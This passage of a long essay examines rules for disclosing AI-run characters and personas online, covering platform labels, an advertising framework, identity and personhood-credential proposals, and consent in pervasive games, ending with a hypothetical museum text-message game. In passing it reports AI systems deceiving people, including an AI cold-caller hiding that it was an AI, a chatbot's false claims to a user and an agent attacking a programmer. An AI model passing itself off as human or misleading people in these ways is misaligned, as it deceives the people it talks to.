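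The platform in the model wants to maximise its commission. While AI content is mediocre, it sets a high penalty to deter people from hiding their use of AI. It relaxes the penalty as the content improves, and drops it altogether once AI is good enough to displace human work, because penalties and labels would then reduce the value of its best material. Compulsory disclosure earns the platform more than detection alone only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate. Once AI content is valuable, more accurate detection reduces the platform's profit under compulsory disclosure. If the model is right, a platform has less commercial reason to look for AI characters as they become more convincing.

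Meta has nevertheless become stricter during 2026, while image generators were improving. It may have had motives that the model leaves out, such as the EU's labelling duties and the press investigations. It may also be at the stage where strictness benefits it.

In Wu and colleagues' model, compulsory disclosure always reduces the amount of AI content without a label and always lowers creators' total profit. But they measure success by profit, content quality and the share of AI content with labels, so a viewer's interest in knowing the truth counts only if it changes what he watches. By these measures, a lonely man who would keep talking to Emily Hart even if he knew she was invented gains nothing from being told.

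Several assumptions matter for applying the results to characters:

- The platform's detector is right more than half the time. The audit that found labels on only 33 per cent of deepfakes suggests that real platforms may fall short of this, and at such rates hiding is more attractive than anywhere in the model.
- Viewers take unlabelled content at face value. If they become suspicious of everything, hiding is worth less, and so is being a real person.
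- Each creator publishes once. Tilda publishes every week, and her followers can catch her as well as the platform.
- Creators who did not use AI can always clear themselves on appeal, at no cost.

### Real people flagged as AI

The last assumption is doubtful. Instagram admits that its systems make mistakes, and *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) warns that the December rules could lead the software to mistake more human work for AI.

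False positives can outnumber correct detections even when a detector is fairly good, because most profiles belong to real people. Wu and colleagues cite research in which leading detectors often scored below 80 per cent. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 profiles feature an AI-generated person, and a detector classifies both kinds of profile correctly 80 per cent of the time. It would catch 40 of the 50 but also flag 190 of the 950 real people, so about five in every six flagged profiles would be human. Instagram can reduce false positives by acting only on detections made with very high confidence, but it would then miss more characters like Tilda.

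People whom Instagram flags by mistake have to rely on Account Status, which some earlier users thought poorly of. Are (2026), in *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*, surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing content about using the tool to check for restrictions and appeal them. The study concludes that Account Status is "merely performative", according to LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory*. Pole dancers have a particular dispute with Instagram over what counts as sexual, so their experience may not predict how appeals about AI will go.

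But if those appeals are slow, a real woman whom Instagram has mistaken for an AI character can recover her reach fastest by turning on the label for AI characters. She would lose some of her audience's trust, and the label would become less reliable for everyone else.

### YouTube, Mastodon and Bluesky

In May 2026, YouTube began adding a label itself when its software detects significant photorealistic AI that the creator hasn't disclosed. It has asked creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that the label now appears directly below a long video or on top of a short one. Viewers learn about the AI without the creator's cooperation, which Instagram's penalty for profiles can't achieve.

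YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect a video's recommendations or earnings. This protects creators who disclose their use of AI and limits the harm from mistaken labels. But viewers see the same label whether the creator disclosed the AI or YouTube detected it, so a creator who doesn't disclose is no worse off when caught unless YouTube imposes a separate penalty. Creators can also overrule the detector by changing the disclosure themselves, except in a few cases where the evidence is strong, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or files whose metadata identifies them as fully AI-generated. Outside those cases, the operator of an AI character can remove a correct label as quickly as a human creator can remove a mistaken one.

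Like Instagram's labels on posts, these describe the video and not the person in it.

Mastodon and Bluesky, two smaller social networks, have labels for automated accounts, whatever the accounts' pictures look like. On Mastodon, an account's owner can tick a box to mark it as automated, and Bluesky has a similar label that bots can apply to themselves. A weather service with no face can use one, while Emily Hart's Instagram account would not have needed one if her creator posted everything by hand. The label would have been false on Horse_ebooks after Jacob Bakkila took over from the program. It also allows only yes or no, so Tilda's agency, which has people answering by day and a language model at night, would mislead somebody with either answer.

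Bot flags, like the "AI creator" label, depend on the owner's honesty. Wu and colleagues list Bluesky, X and Reddit among the platforms that do not require disclosure of AI content.

### The advertisers' own rules

Advertisers have their own standard, the AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework. The trade body IAB published the second version on 18 August 2026, arguing that "trust is everything between a brand and its customers" (IAB, 2026). The framework is voluntary, and the IAB cannot enforce it. Rijo reports that it gives advertisers sixty days to name someone responsible for disclosure.

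Its test is whether the use of AI could materially mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or made by humans, regardless of how much AI was used. A company doesn't need a label if it puts a real photograph of its supplement in front of an AI-generated kitchen, but a retailer needs one if it generates pictures of its furniture from a prompt. A photorealistic AI influencer in a paid advertisement also needs a label, while an animated gecko doesn't. Advertisers can use a sparkle icon or a text label, according to Marketing Dive. Text is probably the better choice, because people in the EU's tests understood icons more easily when they included a word.

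Under the framework, a chatbot that simulates human interaction should be labeled "AI-powered" instead of "AI-generated". That covers the automated replies that Instagram's profile label doesn't mention. But "AI-powered" is vague, because companies also use it for cameras and search engines, and it could describe a human who writes with AI's help. Written copy generally needs no label, so a language model could write all of Tilda's captions and the IAB wouldn't expect her agency to disclose it.

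The IAB has a reason to keep labels few because it represents companies that lose clicks when they disclose. Its materiality test is still sensible for pictures, since viewers have little use for a notice about a cleaned-up background. The test works less well if advertisers decide for themselves what would mislead a reasonable consumer, because they have an incentive to decide that no label is needed.

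### What a profile label leaves out

Suppose Tilda's agency follows Instagram's rule and turns on the "AI-generated profile" label. Her followers now know that the woman in the pictures isn't real, but they can't tell from the label who owns her or whether a person or a program answers their messages.

Those omissions matter most in private messages. A woman who gets a message from one of the men promoting the dating app Goose could learn from the label that he doesn't exist. She still wouldn't know whether Goose, a marketing firm or a freelancer was writing to her, or whether anybody would read her reply.

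Instagram could also ask for the operator's name, which takes up little space. The biography of Liv, one of Meta's own characters, named her operator in four words by calling her an "AI managed by Meta". Image detection software can't verify such a statement. It may find signs of AI in Tilda's face, but it can't tell from her face who pays the agency, so Instagram would have to ask operators for evidence or take their word for it.

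## Which rules have been proposed for AI characters in public, and do they hold up?

Followers can learn from Instagram's profile label that a face is artificial, but not who is behind it. People who propose rules for AI characters disagree about which of those facts matters more. The computer scientist Toby Walsh and the philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to stop machines passing as human. Researchers who study games played in the street think it is acceptable for fiction to blur into real life if players have agreed to it and bystanders are safe. Much recent work on AI agents focuses less on what people believe than on finding whoever is responsible when something goes wrong.

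### A red flag for machines

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposes a law with two duties. Designers would have to make an autonomous system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything" else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of every interaction, whether with people or other software. The name honours Alan Turing, whose test asks whether a machine can pass as human, and recalls a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

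EU law now requires a notice much like Walsh's, but his design duty goes further. It would probably rule out Tilda Rask, the imaginary harbour pilot, because people who see her photorealistic picture away from her profile will take her for a real woman. Walsh compares the duty to a Californian law that requires toy guns displayed in public to be clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones. Unlike a toy gun's colour, a profile label is lost when somebody forwards a clip.

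Walsh conceded that an AI pretending to be human might make interactive fiction more engaging, but he thought the dangers outweighed this. He was especially concerned about people who are easily misled, such as dementia patients or his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered questions through Apple's Siri. When he asked Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Few adults would have mistaken Siri for a human, but Walsh considered the answer a dangerous precedent.

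Walsh also admitted that the 1865 law restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways. Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1896, and Walsh thought society might one day repeal his version too, once AI systems were normal. He evidently doesn't think that day has come, as UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports that he told Australia's National Press Club in February that the country needed new AI laws, and named companions and deepfakes among the products that outraged him.

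Walsh's rule wouldn't cover one of his anecdotes. A friend asked him how a self-service checkout recognised fruit, and Walsh guessed that it used an algorithm. The friend then pointed to a screen behind him that showed a human operator doing the work. Walsh's law would require machines to identify themselves, but not people to admit that they are behind a machine, as Jacob Bakkila was behind Horse_ebooks.

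In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to make it a crime to create them or pass them along. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, he thought offenders deserved the harshest morally permissible punishment, which for him excluded death. The law on forged money similarly punishes both printing a forged note and knowingly spending one. For AI characters, a ban on passing them along could apply to a platform that keeps recommending a character after learning that she is counterfeit.

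It is less clear whether Dennett's ban would cover openly fictional characters. A labelled Tilda can be seen as a prop, like a banknote in a film that does no harm until somebody tries to spend it. But if somebody crops out her label, she "can pass for real", which is what worried Dennett about counterfeit people.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus revived Dennett's idea in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026). He wants the United States to ban presenting machine output as human, except in obvious parody, and to stop chatbots from using the first person. The first-person ban would end most AI fiction, because a character who can't say "I" is hardly a character. It might not protect people much either, since a chatbot can also deceive in the third person. "Billie is blushing because of you" would have been as false as what Meta's chatbot told Thongbue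 Wongbandue.

### Agreeing to be confused

Markus Montola, Jaakko Stenros and Annika Waern wrote the first book on pervasive games, which leave the board or playing field and go on in the streets and at odd hours. Unlike Walsh and Dennett, they value some confusion between the real and the invented. *On the Edge of the Magic Circle* (Montola, 2012) reprints their paper on Momentum, a role-playing game that ran in Stockholm for 34 days in 2006. Its thirty players had a headquarters in a dismantled nuclear reactor. They had agreed beforehand that the designers would try to make it impossible for them to say where ordinary life ended and the game began.

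Such an agreement raises a problem that Donald Patterson describes in a lecture adapted from the book, *The Ethics of Pervasive Games*. Players can't give informed consent unless they understand what they are agreeing to, but if they know everything that will happen, no mystery is left. Patterson suggests some partial remedies: a telephone line to the people running the game, a safe word that stops it, and places clearly outside it.

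Patterson asks whether bystanders can refuse to take part and whether they have to refuse more than once. Some people can't refuse. An ambulance crew has to answer a call about a staged murder, and a caretaker has to deal with whatever the players leave behind. The lecture suggests warning the authorities in advance. It also accepts that surprising people is sometimes the point, as at a birthday party or in a political protest.

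The three researchers have since become more cautious. In *Pervasive Games Ten Years Later*, a roundtable held in 2019, Stenros said they had been "too excited about the possibility of transgressive play" and had said too little about privilege, because they had mostly imagined middle-class players. He thought many of their principles were still valid, but that their perspective had to change once a niche activity became as popular as *Pokémon GO*. It also has to change for a character who can text a million people, because nobody can prepare everyone who might receive a forwarded message, whereas Momentum's organisers could prepare their thirty players.

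Commercial callers may take less care than game designers. Nova (2008), in *Bystander in ubiquitous computing*, worried that even if games were designed to respect bystanders, other technology might not be. In May 2026 an AI "real estate assistant" called Daniel phoned a radio host in Brisbane shortly before she went on air. It didn't disclose at first that it was an AI, and she took several minutes to realise, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

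### Finding who is responsible

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, said openly that it was an AI, so Walsh's notice would have added nothing. Shambaugh needed to know who could switch the agent off.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which roughly means each chat session. Much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance records, the ID could carry or link to the name of the company running the system, the system's safety certificates and any earlier incidents. Different people would see different parts, so that only a government authority, for example, might learn which customer was using the system. A digital signature would make the ID hard to forge. The paper recommends limited experiments, mainly with systems that move money or contact real people, and would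 still let systems without IDs use online services.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a similar "shibboleth rule". Any autonomous agent would have to produce a cryptographic token on demand, showing that it is artificial, which product it is and, if it can learn, who owns it. Both schemes are complicated by the fact that identical copies of a model can work in swarms and hand tasks to one another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will have to identify such agents and tell them apart before it can assign accountability for what they do. The company behind Tilda matters more to her followers than the number of the chat session.

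None of these proposals is ready. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, identity schemes for agents were too early in development for anyone to judge whether they would work at scale. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent exceeds its instructions.

A different approach is to have people prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that an issuer, such as a state, gives to each person at most once. Holders can prove to a website that they are people without revealing who they are, and neither the issuer nor the websites can link their accounts. The scheme relies on AI's inability to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

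Such credentials would do more to limit the number of invented people than to expose any particular one. If Reddit's r/changemyview had accepted only one account per credential from a single issuer, the Zurich researchers would have had to borrow credentials from 33 people to run their 33 accounts. But Tom MacMaster, the real man behind *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, would have qualified for a credential, and one of Tilda's copywriters could use their own to open an account for her.

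### Four objections

*Disclosure By Design* points out that people get used to notices and stop paying attention to them, which weakens the case for the announcement Walsh wants at the start of each interaction. His design duty avoids this problem because people can notice a visible feature, such as rabbit ears, without reading anything. Identifiers also avoid it, since an investigator can look one up later, but that doesn't help someone who is already acting on the belief that the character is human.

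A label may not be enough even when people notice it. Researchers are concerned that reminding people a chatbot is a machine could deepen the attachment the reminder was meant to loosen, since people confide in chatbots partly because they know a machine won't judge them (The State News, 2026).

A label can also spoil a work. Walsh noticed that his law would even make it hard to run a Turing test, since the machine would have to identify itself at the start. The pervasive-games researchers have a good answer to this. The judges have agreed that something may try to fool them, and a rule can allow for that agreement. Most mysteries don't need this exception, because a notice about the AI doesn't give away the solution. But a notice would ruin some works, such as Horse_ebooks, whose effect depended entirely on a false belief about who was writing.

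Dishonest operators won't comply with these rules. Marcus himself expects scammers to be among the first to use tools that let an AI agent telephone people and pretend to be human. Laws against forgery haven't eliminated it, but they let police charge forgers and give shops a reason to check banknotes. Dennett's proposed offence of passing counterfeits along would put similar pressure on platforms, which may otherwise have little reason to act. Walsh told the Press Club that, according to Meta's internal documents, a tenth of the company's 2024 revenue came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. But a platform facing severe penalties might remove real people to be safe.

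Labelling rules that only honest operators follow could even help liars, because labels can make anything unlabelled look more genuine. Personhood credentials avoid this problem because they don't depend on liars' cooperation. Real people would show a credential, which liars would lack unless they had borrowed or bought one.

Adler and colleagues take seriously the objection that identity checks threaten anonymous speech. Anonymity lets people under oppressive governments say what they think, and the researchers fear that institutions overwhelmed by AI will start linking everyone's legal name to a record of what they do online. Their credential is meant to prevent this, but it protects free expression only if people trust it, because a dissident who suspects that the state can trace her will keep quiet even if tracing her is mathematically impossible.

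Companies that sell identity systems now treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which no business would learn who is behind an agent, and only a lawfully authorised body following due process could find out. This is attractive where courts are independent, but a real Amina in Damascus in 2011 would have feared the lawful authority.

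A safer rule would require names only from those who run AI characters and leave human pseudonyms alone. It would not cover MacMaster, but that gap seems worth accepting. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a platform can't easily tell which accounts are exempt without checking everybody. This is a reason to act on complaints about particular characters instead of screening all users.

### Seven norms and their costs

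None of the three positions is sufficient by itself, but each supplies norms that an operator could adopt now.

A standing account label protects people who look at a profile and never think to ask. It can be short: "Fictional character. AI writes the replies. Run by Hollin Raincoats." The label reduces clicks somewhat and doesn't appear on forwarded messages. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that companions should also tell users that they aren't conscious and can't feel emotions. That may matter to someone in love with a chatbot, but this disclosure belongs in the conversation because every line added to the label makes people less likely to read the others.

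Answering sincere questions truthfully protects anyone who has begun to doubt, though it will occasionally break a scene. It is harder to decide which questions count. *Disclosure By Design* separates questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a woman?", to which a model may answer yes. Tilda could therefore say yes when someone asks whether she is a harbour pilot. This is harmless in a ghost story, but a man about to take a dinghy out needs to know that no pilot is advising him on the tide. The rule should therefore cover any question whose answer somebody may act on outside the story, even though the model will sometimes misjudge this and interrupt a player needlessly.

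Naming the operator tells people whom to complain to and who can stop the character. It also exposes a lone artist to harassment, and a satirist to more serious harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that even technical IDs could be stolen or help attackers single out an agent's users. A reasonable compromise is to require a public name from anyone whose character sells things, asks for money or contacts strangers. Other operators could give their names only to the platform and publish a contact address that somebody reads, though the platform's records could still leak.

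People also need a way to leave the fiction. A safe word works for players who have learned it, but a bystander hasn't, so a character has to respond to ordinary phrases such as "stop" or "who is this?" the first time someone says them. Players of the Go Game mistook a hotel employee for an actor, and the employee had no such phrase to use. The way out also has to be in plain language. In Conspiracy For Good, a 2010 game in London, characters gave even the practical instructions, and Stenros and colleagues found that this took up a lot of playing time and was still hard to follow. The main cost of providing a way out is paying someone to answer the phone.

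The ban on invented personal experience in advertising is the easiest norm to defend because it keeps buyers from relying on experiences that never happened. Advertisers lose the warmth of a testimonial, but that warmth helps them only when people believe the testimonial.

In-character claims about emergencies and elections are dangerous because people act on them before they can check, and because they spread without their context. *Dangerous Games* describes how propaganda gains credibility when its targets pass it to one another, much as ARG players recruit their friends, because nobody suspects an outside power. A character's joke about polling hours could spread the same way. But a broad ban would go too far, since it would also cover fiction like World Without Oil, a 2007 educational game that asked players to imagine a sudden oil shortage. The norm should forbid only claims that someone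 might act on today, even though satirists would lose a few good jokes. Examples are claims that a polling station has closed, that an area is being evacuated or that a person is in the water.

Operators need a plan for real events that clash with the story because they can't choose when one will happen, as Electronic Arts discovered in September 2001. The risk is greater with a language model, which may have no information about a disaster that happened an hour ago and will keep chatting cheerfully. The plan consists of a notice written in advance, a rule for starting again, and one person with the authority to pause everything, including scheduled posts. Some pauses will prove unnecessary, and the operator will lose players who don't come back.

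### A lighthouse keeper who answers texts

Suppose a maritime museum on the Irish coast runs a free mystery game called *The Ninth Lamp* from 4 January to 14 February 2027. Its main character is Edwin Pell, a lighthouse keeper who vanished in 1911 and now replies to text messages. People can tell from the year he vanished that he is fictional, as they could from the year 2142 in *The Beast*. They can't tell from it that a language model writes his replies, so his profile says so and names the museum.

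The sign-up page warns players that the story is frightening, that messages will arrive in the evening, and that there will be one event on a beach, but it doesn't mention who killed Pell. Players must then enter a code that the museum sends to their phones. *Dangerous Games* traces the idea of an ARG to a 1903 story by G. K. Chesterton in which a retired major finds the words "Death to Major Brown" spelled out in a bed of pansies. An adventure agency has targeted him because its customer used to live in his house, a mistake that a code like the museum's would have prevented.

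The museum sends the first text in its own voice and explains how to stop, and Pell writes the texts after that. He may invent anything about 1911, but he may not discuss today's weather at sea, anyone currently missing, or any vote. He can wear a jumper from the museum shop in his portrait but can't recommend it. The museum also gives the coast guard the game's dates and a phone number.

Keeping a staff member on duty around the clock for 42 days would take 1,008 hours and cost about €20,000 at €20 an hour. The museum decides that Pell will answer only while his lamp is lit, from six until midnight, which reduces the staffing to 252 hours and the cost to about €5,000. During the day, the phone rings at the museum's front desk, and overnight callers hear a recording that explains the game.

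On the ninth evening, Pell texts a player, "The lamp is out, and I can hear men on the rocks." The writers had approved a 1911 shipwreck, but the model described it in the present tense, and the software that checks Pell's messages did not block it. The player forwards the text to his aunt, who lives near the lighthouse, with Pell's number and no explanation. She writes to Pell, "What men? Are they still in the water?"

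She hasn't asked whether he is human, so a rule that covers only that question wouldn't help her. Her message also looks just like one from a keen player, and a model in the role of Pell would probably describe the drowning men. The museum has prevented this with a simple precaution. The model never sees messages from numbers that haven't signed up. Those senders get a fixed reply instead:

"The message you saw is fiction, from a game run by the museum. Edwin Pell is not real, and AI writes his texts. If you can see anyone in danger yourself, call 112. To talk to one of our staff, ring this number."

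The reply doesn't promise that nobody is in the water, because the museum can't know that. The member of staff on duty rings the aunt a few minutes later and apologises. The aunt has already called the coast guard, where an officer finds the museum's number on file and confirms the story in one call. The drawback of the precaution is that a player can no longer give Pell's number to a curious friend and let the friend discover the mystery by accident.

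The next morning the museum changes Pell's instructions so that every mention of the wreck includes the year. It also tells players what happened, without naming the aunt, and asks them to say "this is a game" when they forward anything.

In the fourth week a real trawler goes missing off the coast. The manager on duty pauses Pell within minutes and sends the prepared notice, which contains no joke and no clue. The museum cancels the beach event. Five days later it asks players whether they want to continue, and Pell writes only to those who say yes. About a fifth never answer, and the museum doesn't ask them again.

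On 14 February Pell sends his last message. An hour later the museum sends one under its director's name, announcing that the mystery is over and there are no further clues. A language model wrote Pell's replies, and two members of staff wrote the letters from his sister. The museum will delete the conversations on 31 March. Until the end of the year, anyone who texts Pell will get the same reply: "The game has finished. Nobody is reading messages sent to this number."
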